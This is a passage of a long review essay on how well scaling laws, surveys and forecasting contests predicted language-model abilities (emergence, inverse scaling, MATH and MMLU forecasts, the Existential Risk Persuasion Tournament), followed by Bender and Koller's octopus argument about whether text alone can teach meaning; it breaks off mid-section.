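GPT-3's arithmetic is a standard example in the dispute over emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

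In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as models grew came from the choice of score. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model that gets most digits of a sum right scores the same as one that gets none. When they gave partial credit on GPT-3's arithmetic, scores rose smoothly with model size.

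janus had described the underlying arithmetic in 2021. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens, and one serious mistake ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time succeeds on about one attempt in 38,000. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement on single tokens can thus take a task from impossible to routine.

nost gave a similar example about knowledge. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with about 100 million parameters named George Washington as every US president, and that a model needed around 3 billion to get the order right. nost gave the models a list of presidents to continue and looked beyond their top guess. The right name was often among the small models' ten most likely answers. nost had thought sudden jumps were very rare, with GPT-3's arithmetic the only known example, but later added that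 BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, had turned up more of them at around 100 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues explained many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter, because a person who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from a nearly correct one. Their explanation also suggests that forecasters should choose a measure that changes before the model starts to succeed regularly. OpenAI did this when it forecast GPT-4's programming ability from the average logarithm of the pass rate, which reveals progress even on problems that small models solve only once in many attempts. In 2020 nobody was forecasting GPT-3's abilities this way. The claim that lower loss brings new abilities therefore held only in part, because the abilities appeared but nobody could tell from the loss curve when they would.

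### When larger models did worse

On some tests, larger models did worse for a time. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" People answered 94% of the questions truthfully and the best model 58%, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Models learn to imitate web text, and better imitators reproduce its misconceptions more accurately. Lin and colleagues expected scale alone to improve truthfulness less than training models with objectives other than imitation.

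The Inverse Scaling Prize, announced in 2022, was a contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winners, the model has to judge whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. Good bets win and bad bets lose in the worked examples, but the final question reverses this pattern. Larger models more often judged the bet by its result.

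Bigger models soon reversed many of these results. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM on the contest's 11 winning tasks and found that performance still got worse with scale on only four, while on six it fell and then recovered. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, so a forecast that extended the earlier decline would have been wrong. On TruthfulQA, the base model of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, and most of the improvement came from post-training. Lin and colleagues' forecast therefore held up well.

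### From scale to general intelligence

In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that can use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Chess programs based on massive search had beaten programs based on expert understanding, and Go, speech recognition and computer vision had followed a similar path. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

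Language models fit this pattern well, and the essay's judgment about which methods would work best was correct. But the essay gave no date or test score and made no prediction about language models, so it doesn't count as a forecast of GPT-3.

The writer Gwern Branwen was much more specific in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written in response to GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales well, training ever larger versions on varied tasks and data will produce increasingly sophisticated behavior. Gwern contrasted this with a weaker version, attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one.

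Gwern argued that the easy patterns in text run out. A model first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together. After that, it can improve only by learning rarer and harder things. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle improves on one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in the text is alive or dead helps even less. On this view, the last small improvements in loss require the most understanding.

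Gwern had never found this argument convincing by itself, because learning to reason might require more text than exists or networks too large to build. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because the curves had not bent where Gwern expected them to. In the essay's question-and-answer section, Gwern answered "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had made numerical predictions of GPT-3's abilities.

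Gwern's essay overstated how much the loss had fallen. It gave GPT-2's loss as 3.3 and GPT-3's as 1.73, a drop of about half. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits (base-2 logarithms), while the GPT-3 figure uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 and the drop was about a quarter. If anything, this strengthens Gwern's case, since a smaller improvement had brought the new abilities.

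The essay's more checkable predictions did unevenly:

| Gwern's forecast in 2020 | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful | By early 2022, models that use only part of the network for each token had passed one trillion; published models that use all of it had reached about 540 billion | Held in part |
| WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, would fall by 10 trillion parameters | GPT-4 scored 87.5%, but its size is secret and "fall" has no stated threshold | Not tested |
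| A thousand times GPT-3's compute would bring the loss to about 1.24 | No developer has published a comparable figure | Not tested |
| GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race | Several companies had built larger models by 2022, and a note added to the essay in 2025 accepts that a race followed | Failed |

Gwern also guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, and that matching people would take 2.2 million times as much compute. That would happen in 2027 if the fastest trend in AI computing continued, though Gwern called this extrapolation irresponsible. Shlegeris and colleagues later found that GPT-3 was already far better than people at guessing the next token, so the starting point was wrong. Their finding also weakens the essay's larger claim that a model as good as a person at predicting text could replace people in any writing job, because GPT-3 could not.

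### nostalgebraist's doubts

nostalgebraist divided the enthusiasts' case into four steps. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data. It could keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left. A model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities. And models will become smarter fast enough along the way for it to matter.

nost accepted everything except the last step. Even if a perfect predictor of text would be generally intelligent, the important abilities might appear only after an absurd amount of further compute. The main evidence that they would come sooner was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nost thought that prompts and personal impressions were poor ways to establish this.

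nost predicted that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. In one passage GPT-3 had written, the wizard Dumbledore was killed and later turned up in a hospital wing. GPT-4 would make this kind of mistake less often, nost wrote, but it would still make it. When publishing the essay in November 2021, several months after writing it, nost warned that it no longer fully reflected nost's views.

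The prediction that models would keep making mistakes held, since OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors. The broader prediction fared poorly. GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-4 scored around the top tenth. On an Advanced Placement calculus exam, the score rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. Even if these gains came from the same abilities becoming more reliable, they were too large for that description to help a reader predict what GPT-4 could do.

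The forecast that language models would make little progress in abstract reasoning was wrong for the models people use. By 2026, systems built on language models were solving open problems in mathematics. Those systems had extensive training after pretraining, so their success does not show that larger base models would have done the same without it.

### Gwern's review

In May 2022, Gwern looked back and made new predictions in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, later adding verdicts in brackets. Scaling had made some research areas nearly obsolete. One was the automated search for better network designs, which, as Sutton's essay would lead one to expect, was a poor use of compute compared with enlarging a standard model.

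After Chinchilla, Gwern expected parameter counts to stop growing and PaLM to remain the largest model that uses its whole network for every token. This revised the 2020 forecast of trillions of parameters and reflected how much the argument had shifted from model size to data.

Predicting a model's abilities did not help much in predicting how companies would behave. The prediction that Gwern later judged most wrong was that the technology giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models directly. ChatGPT came out six months after the prediction, and its popularity pushed the giants to do so.

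Other forecasts remain open. Gwern expected very large vision models to stop falling for images altered to fool them, and in 2025 marked this "not yet proven", partly because researchers had shifted their attention to small models. Gwern also expected models to keep learning continuously after release, but later noted that nobody was using this in practice, although scaling research supported the idea.

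The strong scaling hypothesis has held in part. Simple networks acquired increasingly sophisticated behavior as they grew. No one has tested whether scale alone is enough for general intelligence, because developers also changed the data, the network designs and the later stages of training, and there is no agreed test for it.

### Returns to larger pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Recent work does not show that the scaling laws have stopped working, but it makes the diminishing returns easier to see. A simple power law has no floor, so it implies that the loss will eventually reach zero, which is impossible. With the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used,

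L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

The loss can't fall below E, so scaling can reduce only the part above it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* gives that part a compute exponent of about 0.154, so ten times the compute cuts it by about 30%.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's loss is 2.5 and the floor, below which scaling cannot reduce it, is 1.7. Ten times the compute reduces the 0.8 above the floor to 0.56, so the total loss falls by 9.6%. The next tenfold increase cuts the total by 7.4%, and the one after that by 5.6%. Each increase removes the same 30% of the loss above the floor, but it requires ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the total by less.

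Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward. A smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it, so later developers trained small models on far more text per parameter.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model for chat and a further step in scaling up pretraining. GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o, so a larger pretraining run still helped. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering, scored 87.3%.

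## How accurate were numerical forecasts of test scores?

To predict what a larger model would be able to do, people had to forecast test scores and tasks directly, because scaling laws do not show this. From 2016 on, several groups made such forecasts with numbers and dates. They mostly underestimated how fast progress would be in language, programming and mathematics, and their largest errors were in mathematics. Forecasters were more accurate when they extended an already visible trend, or when they had just revised their views after a surprising result.

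### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. The survey covered 32 milestones, and a few dozen respondents considered each one. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year if it chose to.

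Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the averaged curve reached 50% for some of the milestones in language, code and mathematics. The last column gives the verdicts of Patrick Levermore (2023), who later checked all 32 milestones.

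| Milestone | Even chance by | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | Yes |
| Translate about as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2024 | No |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | Yes |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | No |
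| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | No |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | No |

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, while the respondents had expected about nine by then. The respondents' Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, was 0.21. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The respondents would have scored worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29).

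The total was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. According to Levermore's figures, respondents had given eight milestones at least an even chance of happening by then, but only four of them happened. The other four were all in games or robotics: beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Six more milestones happened although respondents had given them less than an even chance, and five of those involved writing or transcribing language or code. Respondents were therefore about right on the overall pace, but too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about text.

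Levermore assessed the essay milestone just before GPT-4 came out. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 5 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays, but only 2 on each of the two English exams. These scores suggest that AI was close to the essay milestone about three years before the median forecast date. The forecast date for new theorems looks much less accurate, given the open problems that AI systems had solved by 2026, although that milestone also requires a system to choose its own theorems and to succeed routinely.

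### How later surveys moved the dates

AI Impacts, a research group, asked almost the same questions again in June to August 2022 for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Researchers had also run a survey in late 2019, published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*, but they reworded many of the questions, so its results are hard to compare with the others. The next round took place in fall 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part.

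Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for the other 11. On average, the 32 dates moved one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the expected wait shrank by about two years.

Researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved much more. It barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), although GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in those years, and then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey.

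These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave answers averaging 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance by certain years implied 34 years. The wording made a bigger difference than the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it would be a mistake to score a survey's date as precise to within a few years.

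### Extending GPT-3's curves

Lukas Finnveden tried a more mechanical method in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had published the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and seven smaller versions. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. On a test with four choices per question, for example, a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.6.

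Finnveden then plotted these scores against each model's loss and extrapolated the trend with both a straight line and an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. Finnveden used loss instead of model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text. The small models therefore got more data than was efficient, which made size look less useful than it was. Finnveden used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss.

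On these curves, near-perfect scores required at least a thousandfold increase in compute, costing around $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden would have been "somewhat surprised" if a hundredfold increase had been enough, and thought that an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough. Finnveden wrote that a model with near-perfect scores could probably automate much customer service and routine research assistance, but not most economic activity. The forecast specified an amount of compute but no date.

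Google's PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, provided the first check in 2022. Finnveden found in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* that its average score was right on the S-shaped curve, though it did worse than expected at answering factual questions and better on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. GPT-4, which used roughly 60 times GPT-3's compute by an outside estimate, was also close to the trend on average in 2023, but OpenAI had reported results on only four of the benchmarks.

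The extrapolation was accurate over the range these models covered, but the claim about near-perfect scores remains untested. Finnveden didn't treat the agreement as strong evidence, because the average depended on an arbitrary weighting of the categories. Google had also improved its methods since GPT-3, so a model that only matched the curve may have been slightly disappointing.

### One MATH forecast, worked through

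This kind of extrapolation works best when scores have already started to climb. In August 2021, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems without multiple-choice answers. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had released MATH, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two computer vision tests. Forecasters predicted the record as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

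Take the MATH forecast for June 30, 2022, and fill in the record for it:

- **Claim:** the best score would be 12.7%, with a 90% interval around it. An interval of this kind normally leaves a 5% chance that the result will be above its upper end.
- **Date and conditions:** August 2021, for the best score by any machine-learning system on June 30, 2022.
- **Check:** Google announced a score of 50.3% on that very day.
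- **Outcome:** failed. The result was far above the interval.

The forecasters had expected a gain of 5.8 points, but the actual gain was 43.4, more than seven times as large. They had forecast a record of 52% for 2025, so the record rose almost as much in one year as they had expected it to rise in four.

However, if Google had waited one more day, until July 1, the record on June 30 would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecasts for later years would still have been too low. The contest predicted 21% for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024, both well below the score Google had reached by the summer of 2022.

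The forecasters expected a score of 57.1% on MMLU, but Chinchilla scored 67.5%, which was also outside their 90% interval. The two vision results fell within their 90% intervals.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low forecasts. The contest's prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, but Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score. The group gave about a one in four chance that the record would be above 50.3% by 2026, and the record reached that level four years early. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 by how much progress the contest's forecasters expected.

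### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023, with the reasoning behind them. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that by June 30, 2023, the MATH record was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, from GPT-4 itself.

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, which means Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a lower score and was very slightly too optimistic. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile, so that forecast was a little too low. Both results were well inside the 90% interval, which runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better.

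The Hypermind forecasters did worst, even though they had an extra month of information. Their MATH forecast was good, but the MMLU result was far outside their predicted range for the second year in a row.

Two questions are weak evidence of skill, but they do show that it was possible to forecast the pace of progress, at least for forecasts made one year ahead and just after the surprise of 2022.

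### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate and biological weapons, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. Participants tried to persuade one another and could then revise their forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organizers scored the forecasts for those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Four of the 38 were about AI benchmarks or contests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

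| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. A forecaster who gives each of many events a 2.3% chance should see about one in 43 of them happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove such a forecast wrong. But results on all four questions were better than the forecasters expected. Because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all four, these misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. Even so, both groups clearly underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

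AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 without solving the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In July 2026 several scored a perfect 42 out of 42, according to the essay *Hurtling through 2026*.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change or to extend the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than individual forecasters, but no more accurate than the second rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

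### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models, in May and June 2022, just before the jump on MATH. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language, and also on whether solving the field's problems requires linguistic structure and assumptions about language built into the system.

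The survey also asked respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems and how many found benchmarks useful. They underestimated support for linguistic structure and for working with other sciences.

These opinions had no dates or scores, so they can't count as forecasts, but they are a reason to distrust impressions of what "the field" expected. Someone who relied on conversation in 2022 would probably have thought researchers were more confident in scaling than they were. Informal conversations had given Steinhardt the opposite impression, that experts underestimated progress even more than the contest's forecasters did. But when AI experts wrote down probabilities for the tournament, they did better than the generalists.

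### Why the forecasts were too low

The jump on MATH is the best evidence for the view that forecasters gave too little weight to new methods. In 2021 they had seen results only from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 given a few examples. Google set the record with Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. PaLM's scores on ordinary benchmarks had followed the existing trend, so its size alone doesn't explain a rise from 7% to 50%.

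When few people have worked on a test, a low score is weak evidence that the test is hard. The forecasters could have taken a warning from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, on which the record score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. They could have made their intervals wider, even though they could not have been expected to foresee Minerva.

The gain on MATH in the following year had more ordinary causes. Steinhardt guessed at this breakdown:

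| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 was larger than Minerva | 5 |
| OpenAI balanced size and data better, as Chinchilla's developers had advised | 4 |
| More training data overall | 2 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | 8 |
| Less specialized mathematical text | −1 |
| Total | 18 |

By Steinhardt's rough guess, scale and data contributed 11 points and a change of method contributed 8. (The two records are actually 19.3 points apart.) Steinhardt had named most of these sources of improvement in advance, but had forgotten that newer models would train on more data.

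New methods can't explain the second miss on MMLU, because GPT-4 set the record score with five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning for the test. Slow updating by forecasters is a better explanation. In July 2022, the Hypermind median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt calculated was already possible without new ideas, by combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla.

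The superforecasters in the tournament made a similar mistake in the opening stage, when they put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record at 55%. That was less than five points above the result Google had just announced for its Minerva model, and OpenAI passed 55% a year before the forecast date. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had missed the Minerva result, perhaps for lack of time, and they raised their forecasts in the final stage. Some relevant results were also secret. One person who took part in both the contest and the tournament said in a comment on Steinhardt's review that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

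The idea that forecasters underestimated spending has less direct support. Developers spent heavily, and GPT-4 used far more compute than GPT-3. In 2022 Steinhardt thought it "not obvious" that anyone would train a larger model for MATH, and he expected a gain of only a couple of points if they did. The gain in the later breakdown was 5 points, a small part of the total. Finnveden, who estimated costs explicitly, warned that a sudden increase in spending could suddenly improve performance and gave GPT-3 as a possible example. Testing the explanation properly would require forecasts of training budgets alongside the forecasts of scores, to see which went wrong.

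### Excess optimism, and the limits of the tests

Forecasters sometimes expected too much of technology, so their low forecasts for AI did not come from a general habit of expecting little from it. Besides the games and robots in the 2016 survey, forecasters in the Hypermind contest overestimated the score on a vision test that uses images altered to fool the system. They expected 70.4% by June 2022, and the result was 66.6%. In the tournament, both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tons in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

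Whether a forecast proves accurate can depend on the rules of the test. The paper that reported 69.6% on MATH also reported a method that scored about ten points higher, but that result didn't count because the method was trained on data the rules excluded. Weeks later, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs reached 84.3%. The rules also excluded such tools, because a short program can try a thousand possible answers to some contest problems and find the right one without any mathematical insight. A forecast of 80% by mid-2023 was therefore too high, though it would have been nearly right if the rules had allowed these methods.

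Forecasting looks easier than it is on saturated tests, where the best systems already score close to the maximum. Once a model scores 86% on MMLU, a forecast of 90% for the next year can be too low by at most 10 points. Finnveden made the related point, when discussing PaLM, that almost-solved benchmarks provide little information about how fast models are improving.

Leaked questions cause the opposite error. If a model has seen the answers in its training data, its score rises faster than its ability, and a forecast that was right about ability looks too low. Leaks could explain some of the misses on MATH and MMLU, whose questions had been public for years by the time of the later results. They are a poor explanation for the Olympiad result, because the Olympiad sets new problems every year. Both groups in the tournament had given that result a lower probability than they gave the actual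 outcome of any other question.

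## Why did some linguists hold that text alone cannot teach meaning?

The forecasters disagreed about how soon language models would reach high scores. Some linguists doubted that a high score would show understanding at all. The best-known argument came from Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn what the text means, however much of it there is. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

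The linguists objected to papers that described models such as BERT as "understanding" language. They accepted that the models were useful and might well become parts of a system that did understand language.

### Form, intent and conventional meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, such as getting someone to open a window. It always concerns something outside language, though that can be a bank account or an imaginary world as well as a physical object. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and intents:

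M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding means recovering the intent i from the expression e.

An expression also has a conventional meaning, the part that stays the same wherever people use it. Each language supplies its own relation between expressions and the set S of conventional meanings:

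C ⊆ E × S

"It's cold in here" always describes the temperature of a place, but the speaker may want the listener to close a window, fetch a coat or simply agree. The listener starts from the conventional meaning and uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. This can be difficult, as when a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" and the person has to work out that this means putting a hand inside a coat.

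Conventional meanings also connect language to the world, because we need some way to interpret them, such as checking whether a sentence is true. M and C therefore both pair expressions with something outside the text. A language model's training data contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller concluded that a model cannot learn either relation from it.

### The octopus

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen any of the things they discuss, but it is good at statistics and eventually can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

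Small talk goes well because its purpose is mostly social. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can't try the design. But B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so the octopus sends that. A accepts the reply as meaningful only because A supplies the meaning. The octopus finally fails when a bear attacks A, who needs advice on making a weapon from sticks.

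The argument draws on two older ones. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. Searle argued that this person would not understand Chinese, even if the answers were as good as a Chinese speaker's. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Bender and Koller went further than Searle and argued that a machine that had learned only from form would eventually give bad answers.

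Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would fail even if it could listen for as long as it liked. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, they wrote, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a good argument against the view that memorizing is enough, but a weaker one against the view that the octopus could generalize, since a learner that has worked out how catapults behave doesn't need a stored reply for each one.

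Bender and Koller also rejected the idea that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word from someone who was looking at the same object with them, but not from someone behind a screen.

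These studies are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, which get far more text. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, reports that an average American child has heard 10 to 50 million words by age five. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Also in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues made a related argument in *Experience Grounds Language*, but treated learning meaning as a matter of degree. They described a series of "world scopes", the kinds of information a learner can draw on, and argued that a learner can pick up more aspects of meaning as it gets information beyond text. Bender and Koller agreed with this, and their own argument does not rule out learning meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations that record whether the listener understood.

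Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, added the memorable name "stochastic parrot" and a list of harms. They defined a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning" (quoted in Weil, 2023, *You Are Not a Parrot*). They warned about the environmental and financial costs of ever larger models and about web text that overrepresents dominant viewpoints. They recommended documenting datasets carefully instead of taking in everything on the web. Those concerns don't depend on whether text can teach meaning, and the paper doesn't offer a new proof that it can't.

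### A definition and a prediction

Bender and Koller's argument contains a claim about what counts as meaning and a prediction about behavior. If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, then a model without such a link has no meaning, however well it scores on tests. A critic can reject that definition, but no benchmark can refute it. Test results can, however, provide evidence for or against the prediction that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

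Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of language researchers, argued in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that the octopus story was meant to illustrate a gap, not to serve as a test. Bender had said much the same in the online chat at the conference where the octopus paper appeared, explaining that the point was to show what was missing from the octopus's input, not when it could fool A. But in the same chat, Koller agreed with the prediction that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form.

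As Michael pointed out, it is a very weak one, because it requires only that some test exists that the system will fail. Critics can always propose another test, however many a model passes. At a 2015 symposium, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". The answer turned out to be sensible, because researchers later found flaws that made the test easier than intended, but someone who gives it every time a system passes can never learn anything from a test.

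Bender and Koller treated translation similarly. They wrote that if models trained on separate texts in two languages ever matched ordinary translation systems, their argument would imply that accurate translation does not require understanding. That protects the definition, but it also means that translation can't be used as evidence for it.

The linguists' prediction can still be scored on the several tasks they named, but it applied only to systems trained purely to predict strings. They excluded models trained on images and models fine-tuned on tests that label how one sentence relates to another. Post-trained systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore don't test the prediction cleanly.

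### Can a learner infer what the text leaves out?

The most contested step in the argument goes from "meaning is not in the training data" to "a system cannot learn it". Michael objected that machine learning systems often infer things that are not in their data. In a hidden Markov model, for example, each observation depends on a state that nobody observes, and an algorithm can sometimes recover the states from the observations alone. Matching the recovered states to the real ones then takes much less information than learning the whole model, though the algorithm must be given the kind of structure to look for.

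Michael extended the octopus story to colors. In his version, the octopus learns from the messages alone where every color word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of those words mean. It then swims to the surface, and A shows it what "light", "warm" and the rest look like. The octopus can now pick out lavender, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael said it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

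Bender accepted part of this in the chat, saying that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could in principle combine it with the structure of the text and get "a long ways". That changes the question from whether text can teach meaning to how much outside information a learner needs.

Computer code suggests that a model might need very little beyond text to learn meaning. Programmers write unit tests, which are short checks that code gives the right result. A typical test states that a function f, given x, returns a particular value. A model that has to predict that value in effect has to run the function. Bender and Koller acknowledged that unit tests could teach a model what code does, but said that its developers would first have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, which they counted as partial grounding. Michael replied that the tests are easy to recognize from their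 form, so an ordinary tendency to pick up useful patterns might be enough.

Michael did not think this fully refuted the argument. A learner that only observes may mistake correlations for causes and then generalize badly when circumstances change. A model that answers factual questions may only be reproducing claims common in encyclopedias or news reports, which are often but not always true.

### What a learner can prove from assertions

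Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the dispute over unit tests into mathematics. They gave a learner access to an "assertion oracle", which says whether two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if the values are the same, and 0 otherwise.

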